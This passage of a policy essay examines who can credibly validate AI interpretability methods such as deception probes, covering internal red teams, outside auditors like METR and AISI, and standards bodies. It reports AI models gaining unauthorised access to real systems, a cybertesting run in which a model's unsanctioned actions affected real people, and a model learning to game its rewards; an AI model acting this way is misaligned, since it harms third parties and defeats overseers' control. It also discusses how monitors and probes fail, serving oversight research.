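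A developer has little independence when it vouches for its own method. At Anthropic, the same people designed the method, picked the layer, wrote the rubric and decided which cases to publish, and their employer wanted to release the model. The company also has an interest in how the public understands the method. Its paper warns that individual claims in the explanations can be false, but its public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who believed the subtitle would treat a lack of incriminating explanations as proof of innocence.

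Accountability depends on what the company discloses. Members of the US Congress wrote to Anthropic about the incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In the letter, which came from the Office of Rep. Casar, they asked the company to publish its experiments on what the models had believed. They also complained that it was unwilling to provide information they had already requested.

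Self-assessment is therefore good enough for finding leads to investigate, but a poor basis for claiming that a danger is absent. That claim would rest on the developer's own estimate of how often the method misses things, and too low an estimate would make release easier.

### What makes a red team more than a second opinion

A colleague who reads a draft and finds it persuasive adds only a second opinion. An internal red team can provide better evidence if it meets three conditions. The people who plant faults in the models should be different from the people who look for them. Those looking should not know which models have faults, or whether any do. If the method fails, the result should go to someone who can stop a release.

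Anthropic met the first two conditions when it tested its own audit on three overt saboteurs and two innocent models. Treutlein and colleagues ran an automated auditor on all five models and produced about 2,100 transcripts for each. Sam Bowman, who does the equivalent job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. The audit relied on behaviour rather than interpretability, but the same design would work for an NLA.

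The audit's verdicts were correct, but the test exposed a weakness that the verdicts alone would not have shown. The automated auditor's reports and average scores identified only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but averaging obscured their scores, and Bowman caught them by reading the worst transcripts himself. A developer that dropped the human reader to save time would have missed two of the three saboteurs, even though none of them tried to hide.

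Bowman is also a co-author of the study. Testing the person who does the real job is good practice, but that person should not help write up the result. In a stricter version, a separate team would choose the models, keep the answers and write the report whatever the outcome.

The third condition matters because people can overrule a correct warning. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for faulty training environments, such as tasks that a model can pass by cheating. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company was also creating environments faster than it could check them. In April 2026 it froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use. It now plans stricter rules for dismissing warnings. A red team that tests an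 interpretability method should also check what people do with correct warnings.

Internal checks can also stop work when managers support them. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing signs that the model was learning to game its rewards.

### Internal review of risk reports

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team is a standing group that reviews the company's safety arguments. The team's first published review concerned Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. The stress-testing team and the outside evaluator METR each reviewed the report, which went through several rounds of revision with both.

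In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) says the internal review team had all the information available to the report's authors. The team checked the facts, independently analysed many of the results and wrote a critique. Both groups of reviewers accepted the overall conclusion but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Anthropic published their reviews without settling every disagreement, so readers can see where informed people differed.

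Speed was the main problem. The exercise took about six months and required information from hundreds of people. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and published the report in late October, so the review could not have affected the release. It did contribute to changes in how Anthropic trains later models. Anthropic has since committed to similar reports for all models that advance the frontier. For Mythos Preview, it gave the stress-testing team the passages it withheld from the public.

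The reviewers' independence is harder to judge. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, who wrote the internal review of the Opus 4 report, both co-authored the later NLA paper. They would be well qualified to review a future report that relied on NLAs, but they would be judging a method they helped develop. A simple rule would bar anyone who worked on a method from reviewing its validation.

Who receives the review also matters. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises how Anthropic handled some tests of dangerous capabilities in that model. One team ran the tests, the stress-testing team criticised the results, and both reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The chief executive then made the decision. The warnings therefore reached someone who could stop the release, but he also had more to gain from it than almost anyone else.

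### Effective challenge in banking

Banks have long had to question the statistical models they use to predict, for example, which borrowers will fail to repay. The people who build these models tend to believe in them. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes "effective challenge", in which experts analyse a model critically and get it changed where necessary. These experts need "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change.

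Reviewers also need standing, which is easy to overlook. Even a brilliant, independent reviewer does not provide effective challenge if nobody has to answer their memos. At an AI developer, standing might mean that a release document can't cite an interpretability result until the reviewer has approved the method for that use, and that only a named executive can overrule the reviewer and must do so in writing.

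Under the guidance, a bank's internal auditors check whether its system for managing models is rigorous and whether staff follow it. They generally don't repeat the validation. An AI developer's internal auditors would ask whether the company keeps a list of the methods its release decisions depend on, when someone last validated each one and on which model, and who dismissed any failures. They would not need to retrain a probe. At the imaginary developer that reused its deception probe a year later, this check would have revealed the problem in an afternoon. To be independent, the auditors should report to the board rather than to the executives responsible for releases.

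Arguments that cite banking as a precedent may rely on outdated rules, because regulators weakened them in 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011. According to the consultancy Management Solutions (2026), the old guidance applied to supervised banks of any size. The new version is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. It covers a bank's credit model but excludes generative AI, so it would not cover an NLA.

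The new text also places less weight on how a bank structures its risk department, and states that the quality of validation depends instead on how rigorous the review is. This is reasonable for banks, because they eventually find out whether a model was right. A validator can compare last year's predictions with the loans that went bad, which will in time show whether a review was too lenient. AI developers have no similar record of which models turned out to be deceptive. A lenient review of a deception detector could go unnoticed for years, so the reviewer's independence matters more at an AI developer than at a bank.

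### What colleagues are likely to miss

Employees of one company tend to learn from the same papers, use the same tools and agree on which problems are important. Suppose the developers of a method and an internal red team would each overlook a serious flaw in it 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would overlook it 4 per cent of the time. If half of each team's misses come from an assumption they share, the figure is

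0.1 + 0.9 × (0.1 / 0.9)² = 11 per cent.

Adding more reviewers who share the assumption can never bring it below 10 per cent.

For interpretability, one such assumption is that planted faults resemble natural ones. If a red team plants behaviours with the same recipe its colleagues used to develop a method, the method may pass for that reason alone. The team could reduce this risk by using test models that outsiders have built. An assumption nobody has noticed is harder to guard against. Anthropic's researchers warned that their training did not guarantee true explanations, but it was a researcher outside the company who compared true accounts with nearly identical false ones.

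Shared incentives are even harder to remove. Even honest red team members may know that a finding against the method could delay a product their colleagues have worked on for months. Their salaries, prospects and often shares depend on the same company. Separate reporting lines and blind tests make results harder to bias, but the company still decides how many tests to run, when to stop, and whether to tell anyone outside about a failure.

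## What can outside auditors establish?

Outside auditors do not work for the developer and may not share its assumptions, but they can check only what the developer or the law allows them to see. METR, the UK's AISI and a few others have done enough auditing for us to judge their records by the same criteria of competence, access, independence, accountability and speed.

### Three depths of checking

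To check whether a developer's interpretability method works, an auditor can read the developer's validation, rerun it, or design a new test. Reading can expose a missing control or a conclusion that doesn't follow. Rerunning the method on the same test models also exposes bugs and misreported numbers. In a new test, the auditor plants behaviours in models the developer has never seen, includes some models without planted behaviours, and scores the method on all of them.

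Only a fresh test reliably catches one common and quite innocent error. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a deception probe, each with a true sensitivity of 80 per cent, and tries them all on the same 14 planted behaviours. Any one version has a 0.8¹⁴ = 4.4 per cent chance of finding all 14. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is

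1 − (1 − 0.8¹⁴)²⁰ = 59 per cent.

The developer keeps that version and reports its score of 14 out of 14. Anyone who reruns the validation gets the same score, because the same probe gives the same readings on the same models. But on 14 new behaviours, the probe would miss about three on average. A reader could ask how many versions the developer had tried, but would have to trust the answer.

### What METR checked in Anthropic's risk reports

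The first of these reviews, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4. METR received the unredacted report, the draft internal review, sample data from alignment assessments, and the evidence behind Anthropic's ruling that Opus 4 was below the company's threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm and interviewed key employees. It asked, among other things, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report.

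An earlier version of METR's review raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After METR and Anthropic revised their documents, 3 significant and 9 minor issues remained. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that it would not write down and that Anthropic's evaluations might not reveal.

A validated interpretability method would be most useful for settling this kind of disagreement. But the internal material that METR lists included no activations and no method it could run. METR asked the right question about the monitors and got its answers in writing and in calls, so on this point it reviewed Anthropic's validation without testing it.

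METR (2026) had similar access for its March review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public and answers to more than two dozen questions.

The review METR published in May 2026 was more critical. Anthropic had cited a survey of its own staff to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it based on Anthropic's report alone.

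METR agreed with the claim about the model but rejected the evidence for it, which a developer has little reason to do in its own release document. METR could do this because it had tested the model independently. An auditor reviewing interpretability evidence could similarly conclude that a model is probably honest but that the probe in question doesn't show it.

In its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, given its alignment assessment. One limitation it lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It has previously tried to measure this recognition with white-box analysis. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had to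 take any interpretability results in it as given. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither.

METR's *Updates* page describes two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic in March 2026 and one at OpenAI in October, the second with an employee of Redwood Research. The testers attacked each company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities in both. This is close to a fresh test, because the testers chose attacks that the developer had not prepared for. However, they tested whole monitoring systems, so auditors may learn little about a particular interpretability method when a monitor fails.

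The table shows which kinds of checking have happened for interpretability. Fresh tests exist, but only for methods and models that anyone can download.

| Depth | Public methods on open models | A developer's own method on its frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Routine | The most that METR's reviews of risk reports amount to |
| Rerunning | Possible with the code and NLAs that Anthropic released, though outsiders have mostly run new tests | No known case |
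| Testing afresh | Done for activation oracles on 61 small models with planted quirks, and for deception probes in the sandbagging game | No known case, although METR's attacks on agent monitors come close |

### Employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. The company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

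Сизов (2026) describes more of METR's terms of access in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified.

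These terms improve on those of the August review, when Anthropic could have blocked publication entirely. They also let METR watch a method being built, so it can learn how many versions of a probe failed before the one in the release document.

Who should pay auditors is less settled. METR relies on donations, while Anthropic is paying Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic, when it announced this arrangement, said pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards.

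This is hard to reconcile with the principle that evaluators should not depend financially on the developer. Accenture is large enough to survive losing a client, but its evaluation team might not be. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it may not welcome a finding that makes its clients nervous.

### What the public gets to see

In November METR published two documents based on unusually deep access to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.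 Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from this assessment, which is broader than the categories in the October terms. It said it made the redactions to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

Earlier redactions had mattered much less. In 2025 METR judged Anthropic's redactions small and justified, and persuaded the company to summarise one important passage it had removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it notes.

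*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what an outside reader can add. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

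Without the evidence, though, outsiders can rely on METR's verdict only as far as they trust METR. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent auditor might have read it differently. Validation results for an interpretability method should remain more useful after redaction. An auditor could report that a probe caught 27 of 30 planted behaviours and wrongly flagged one of 60 models that had none, without revealing which layer it reads or how the model works. Readers could assess those figures much more easily than a general opinion that the probe "appears sound".

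### Testing claims one by one

An auditor with access still needs to know what to test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, organises its embedded evaluations around testing each of the developer's stated claims. This design suits interpretability because it forces the developer to state something that could turn out to be false. An evaluator would find little to test in "Our white-box analysis found no cause for concern". A more useful claim would be "This probe flags at least 90 per cent of direct lies by this model, with no more than one false alarm per thousand tasks", because an evaluator could show it to be false and could use its figures to work out how many test cases to build.

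Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. AI companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Her point applies most strongly to broad claims about loss of control. An auditor can already measure a probe's error rate on planted lies, but won't know how well that rate carries over to natural ones.

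### A government institute as auditor

Unlike METR and Accenture, AISI belongs to a government and needs neither donations nor a developer's fees. Its researchers largely ran the sandbagging game, a blind test of white-box methods. AISI has also published its own failure to read its probes correctly, which probably makes it better placed than most to judge someone else's probes.

AISI's own testing has also shown that auditors can do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model's actions affected real people and organisations.

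AISI disclosed the incident publicly in August and has since changed how it handles internet access. In October it released an independent report alongside Anthropic's assessment, so readers could compare two accounts of the same behaviour. METR has also disclosed two of its security incidents from 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. An evaluator that holds a frontier developer's activations or test models would be a more attractive target for attackers.

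AISI and METR can work quickly when the test is familiar. AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release, and METR does the same for some Anthropic and OpenAI models. Reviewing arguments takes longer. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's July models in November, when it could influence only later decisions.

### Reviewing DeepMind's safety case from outside

A review of Google DeepMind's work shows how much outsiders can establish with almost no access. DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances, to cause such harm. It used behavioural tests to argue that Gemini did not have enough of one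 or the other.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). DeepMind clarified what its main claim meant before the reviewers began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers' most interesting objection was that severe harm doesn't require great stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a mistaken software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases someone with privileged access made a change that got through ordinary controls without anyone having to hide it. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which was $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, but CrowdStrike's update exceeded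 it, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm therefore looks too strong.

The reviewers had to choose a threshold themselves because DeepMind had not defined severe harm. They also could not tell:

- whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on releasing the model, or had written it only as research;
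- whether "the model" included the tools, memory and guardrails around it;
- which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use it, for what, and under what oversight;
- how long the conclusion would hold, given that DeepMind was working to improve some of the very abilities the model was supposed to lack.

They also lacked the hazard analyses that engineers in other safety-critical industries normally produce, because DeepMind had published none with its paper. DeepMind could have supplied any existing item on this list without giving anyone access to the model's weights.

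The reviewers found serious problems by reading carefully, which is a good argument for publishing safety cases. But careful reading would have been less effective if DeepMind had relied on a deception probe. DeepMind released its behavioural tests, so outsiders can run them. Without access to Gemini's activations, outsiders could have asked sensible questions about how a probe was validated, but they could not have found out whether it worked.

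### Would an auditor notice irrelevant internal evidence?

More access helps only if the auditor can use it. Yoo (2026) tested this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, using Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 7B as the auditor. In each of 60 cases, the model had to report on a passage from a law or policy about AI, identifying the issues and citing evidence. Yoo ran ten versions of each case, varying only the evidence that came with the passage, which produced 600 reports.

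Some versions came with notes drawn from the text. Others came with white-box evidence about how a second model, Gemma 2 2B, had processed the passage. The white-box evidence consisted of sparse autoencoder features, words suggested by middle layers, effects of steering, and plain-language guesses about the activations. In the control, the auditor received white-box evidence from a different case and was not told. Human reviewers wrote reference answers in advance and scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. For misuse of evidence, 5 is the worst score.

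| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correct | Tied to the text | Useful | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| White-box evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| White-box evidence from another case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

When the auditor was given evidence from another case, 39 of the 60 reports were still largely correct. All 60 got the worst score for misuse, because any use of another case's evidence counts as misuse. The auditor could reach a sound conclusion from the passage and then cite unrelated evidence for it. Only 3 of the 39 largely correct reports warned that the evidence was weak.

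The number of times a report cited the model's internals was no guide to the report's quality. Reports cited about ten items on average whether or not the white-box evidence was relevant, compared with about four when the auditor had only notes on the text. The auditor cited the readable labels on autoencoder features especially often, using 93 per cent of those available in the normal version and 96 per cent in the swapped one.

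Combining notes with white-box evidence produced the most useful reports, but the combination contained about 23 items on average, compared with 3 in the notes alone. Yoo therefore can't say whether the internal evidence helped because the notes kept the auditor focused on the text or for some other reason.

We should be cautious about applying these results to real audits. Both models are small and far behind those an auditor would use at the end of 2026. Yoo did not test whether people would make the same mistake, did not calibrate the quality of the tools, and used a stand-in for a real activation oracle. The task limits the results even more, because a policy passage contains its own answer and the white-box evidence was never essential. An auditor investigating whether a model is deceptive has no such text. Irrelevant evidence might then mislead the auditor, or the auditor might examine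 the evidence more carefully because it needs it.

Even so, the experiment suggests a simple way to test an auditor, human or AI, before relying on it. The tester gives the auditor internal evidence from the wrong model and checks whether the report changes. If the auditor writes much the same report with the same confidence, the internal evidence contributed nothing. Because this tests the investigator rather than the tool, it would also help locate the tool-to-agent gap seen in AuditBench. AI reviewers already take part in this work. METR delegated much of its analysis of the Hugging Face attack to AI agents, and Anthropic's August risk report includes a review by Claude.

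### Capacity, capture and borrowed tools

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because it is too small. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands of employees and millions of users. METR has had funding commitments of around $71 million since August, and Accenture could supply many more people, but neither will ever watch everything that happens at a frontier developer.

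Vouching for a method is a much smaller job. Suppose an auditor wanted the minimum evidence for claiming that a behaviour is absent, which would require 59 models with planted behaviours and 59 without. The human team in the sandbagging game had 240 hours for five models. At that rate, 118 models would take about 5,700 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work. Six people could do it in half a year, and automated investigators could do it faster. Someone would still have to build the models, and the auditor would have to start long before the release that the audit was meant to inform.

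Gyges considers capture the more serious problem. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through intermediaries, to a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to decline the audit.

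METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts it can't remove. Its published criticism is better evidence of its independence. A fully captured reviewer would be unlikely to have said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, or that its models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. But METR also agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low in October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026. That agreement doesn't show whether METR was honest or lenient, because either kind of reviewer would have agreed if the risk really was low.

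The way to tell them apart is to test the auditor on known errors. Anthropic, or preferably someone independent of both organisations, could give METR a risk report containing a few deliberate errors, such as a probe validated on the wrong model, and count how many METR found. METR has already caught one accidental error, the miscounted survey answer.

Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Withdrawing would be embarrassing, because Anthropic made its commitment publicly and signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But embarrassment is a weak sanction when a release is worth billions, and METR's right to publish is most useful while the arrangement still gives it something to report.

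Embedded evaluators also depend on the developer's own tools, which can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had gained access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts containing another incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic noticed these transcripts only in August, while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

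Knowing that an outsider would read the transcripts evidently helped. But if Anthropic had not noticed the gap, METR could have received an incomplete set with no reason to suspect it. An evaluator who searches with the company's software, or asks the company's model to review the results, will tend to miss the same things the company does.

Auditors can avoid much of this problem by planting new behaviours in a model themselves, which tests the developer's tools along with everything else. If METR planted a behaviour in a copy of a Claude model and Anthropic's monitors didn't detect it, METR would know that some part of the process had failed, even if it couldn't yet say which. METR would need permission to fine-tune the copy and to withhold from Anthropic what it had planted, and it is not clear that employee-like access extends that far.

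## What can standards bodies and open replication add?

An auditor who plants behaviours in a model has to decide how many to plant, what counts as finding one and what to report. If every auditor decides alone, nobody can compare two audits. A standards body could settle these questions for all auditors. Researchers could settle some of them without an official body, by repeating one another's experiments on models that anyone can download.

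### Five jobs for a standards body

A standards body's most basic job is to define terms, so that two laboratories that call a circuit "faithful" have measured the same thing. It can also prescribe a test procedure and set the score a method must reach to pass. For a deception probe, the procedure might specify how to plant lies, how many harmless conversations to include and who keeps the answers.

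Standards also apply to testing laboratories, which accreditation bodies usually assess against ISO/IEC 17025. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same samples to many laboratories, withholds the correct answers and compares the results.

A proficiency test can help distinguish a bad method from a bad laboratory. Suppose six laboratories run the same probe on 20 models, each with a planted behaviour. Five laboratories detect the behaviour in 17 models, and the sixth in only 9. If the sixth had the same 85 per cent detection rate as the others, and the cases were independent, it would detect 9 or fewer less than once in 20,000 rounds, so it is probably using the probe wrongly. If all six laboratories miss the same three models, the fault is more likely to lie in the probe.

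### What the existing documents cover

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) lists terminology and testing methods among the areas that urgently need AI standards. The word "interpretability" is a good example. According to the blog post *AI Interpretability, Explainability and the mechanistic reality that Compliance Frameworks miss*, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework uses "explainability" for the mechanisms behind a system's decisions and "interpretability" for what its outputs mean in context. Researchers who study activations use "interpretability" for roughly what NIST calls explainability. A developer could therefore satisfy a contract that required interpretability in NIST's sense without examining any activations.

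NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. A bank's model may correctly refuse a loan while the accompanying explanation gives the wrong reason. One way to test an explanation is to delete the parts of an image that it marks as important and measure how far the classification score falls. But researchers were still developing such measures in 2021, and the report does not prescribe one, partly because experts and the public need different levels of detail.

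A developer can defeat a method it knows about. Some explanation methods query a model with slightly altered inputs, and researchers have built classifiers that behave differently on those inputs, which can hide a bias from the method. A standard test would need to include attempts of this kind. It would also need to measure whether explanations are faithful to the model. Ward, in *Interpretability evaluation*, distinguishes this from whether they satisfy their audience, and a test of satisfaction alone could approve a persuasive but false explanation.

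The closest international document is ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), from two global standards organisations. It is a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard. Its stated scope is to describe approaches and methods that can meet the explainability objectives of various groups, which is different from setting a score. About two of its more than 60 pages cover evaluating a system's explainability component. An ISO/IEC draft includes headings on confirmation bias and over-interpretation, which are familiar risks in labelling sparse autoencoder features.

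ISO and IEC also have a standard for how organisations manage AI, ISO/IEC 42001, and another for the bodies that certify those organisations, ISO/IEC 42006. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could support a developer's claim that it reviews its methods on schedule, but it could not show that a probe detects lies.

Recent guidance on evaluations is more specific but mostly concerns black-box tests. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft voluntary practices. NIST acknowledged that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge and said it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. Probes serve as alarms when monitoring AI after release, and Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe validated methods for such monitoring as still at an early stage.

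Evaluators have written guidance too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. It covers tests in which software grades a model's responses. It doesn't cover how to test how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, construct new tests or interpret results, which make up most of what an auditor of a deception probe needs. For tests of AI agents, it refers readers to other work, including an example protocol by METR.

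Some of the advice still applies. The Network tells evaluators to check automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample. This would apply to AuditBench, where one model judged whether another had guessed the planted behaviour. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, propose statistical models that separate the sources of variation in benchmark scores. On AuditBench, a similar statistical model could estimate how much the results depend on the behaviour and how much on the way it was planted. This would help determine how many independent cases its 56 models provide.

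The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are responsible for the formal standards that support the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's 2023 request to them covered ten subjects, including risk management, accuracy, human oversight and conformity assessment, but had no separate item for validating interpretability methods. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more relevant. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means that a result should not come from a flaw in the test, should hold outside the test and should recur when someone else repeats the test. A developer that offered a probe's readings as part of an evaluation would have trouble showing external validity for strategic deception.

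### The nearest thing to a proficiency test

NIST has already run blind tests of methods that look for hidden faults in AI models. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a US government programme on trojans, which are planted faults that stay dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. Contracted research teams submitted detection algorithms, and NIST ran them on a secure system against models without revealing which ones contained trojans. Successive rounds were meant to get harder. Each had training, test and holdout sets, and was also designed to test what makes trojans hard to detect. NIST released datasets and hosted an open leaderboard so that outsiders could take part.

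This is close to what interpretability needs, but the teams submitted different algorithms, so a low score could reflect a poor idea or poor execution. They also submitted software, so the programme did not test human investigators. The arrangement would suit a probe, which runs unattended, better than a natural language autoencoder, whose output someone has to interpret.

In August 2026 NIST launched Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme for blind testing of AI models. NIST acts as a neutral third party and keeps the test data secret. Bordoloi (2026), in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*, reports that the programme begins with image analysis in three domains, including quantum science. It does not test interpretability methods, but if NIST can keep test images secret, it could probably do the same with models that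 have planted behaviours.

| Job | Nearest existing work | What is missing for interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | NIST's framework and the ISO/IEC specification | Definitions that match researchers' use of the terms |
| Test procedure | Guidance from NIST and the International Network | Procedures for methods that read activations |
| Pass mark | Outside the scope of that guidance | Agreed error rates for each use |
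| Accreditation | ISO/IEC 17025, for testing laboratories in general | A validated test to accredit laboratories for |
| Proficiency test | TrojAI | Tests of investigators, and behaviours other than trojans |

### Is it too early for a pass mark?

Interpretability methods may change too fast for a pass mark to be useful. Teams in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game used sparse autoencoders, and by February 2026 the company was auditing Claude Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders. The ISO/IEC specification was already in draft in October 2024 and came out in September 2025. If a pass mark for one method took that long, it could be published after developers had moved to another.

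A badly chosen pass mark could also do harm. On one SAEBench test, Chanin's perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 trained ones. If a standards body had set its pass mark between those scores, it would have rejected the perfect autoencoder and approved 11 worse ones.

Even a good test loses value once developers tune their methods to it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry department for the International Network, warns that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming or limit innovation. NIST seems to share some of this caution. In August, NIST (2026) invited comments on a framework for evaluating AI systems. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that organisations would use it to build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests".

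However, these arguments apply mainly to pass marks, and a standards body could begin with rules for reporting. Biologists did this in 2001 with the MIAME standard for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. MIAME specifies what researchers must report so that others can interpret and reproduce an experiment. ISED proposes that AI evaluators report the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest.

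Under ISED's rules, the imaginary developer whose probe caught 90 of 100 planted lies would have to name the decision the test was meant to inform, the layer and threshold it used, and the version of the model. It would also have to report a 95 per cent confidence interval for the probe's sensitivity, about 83 to 94 per cent, and disclose that its own employees ran the test. An interpretability standard should also require the developer to disclose how many probes it tried before choosing this one. These requirements would apply whether or not the probe was the best available method.

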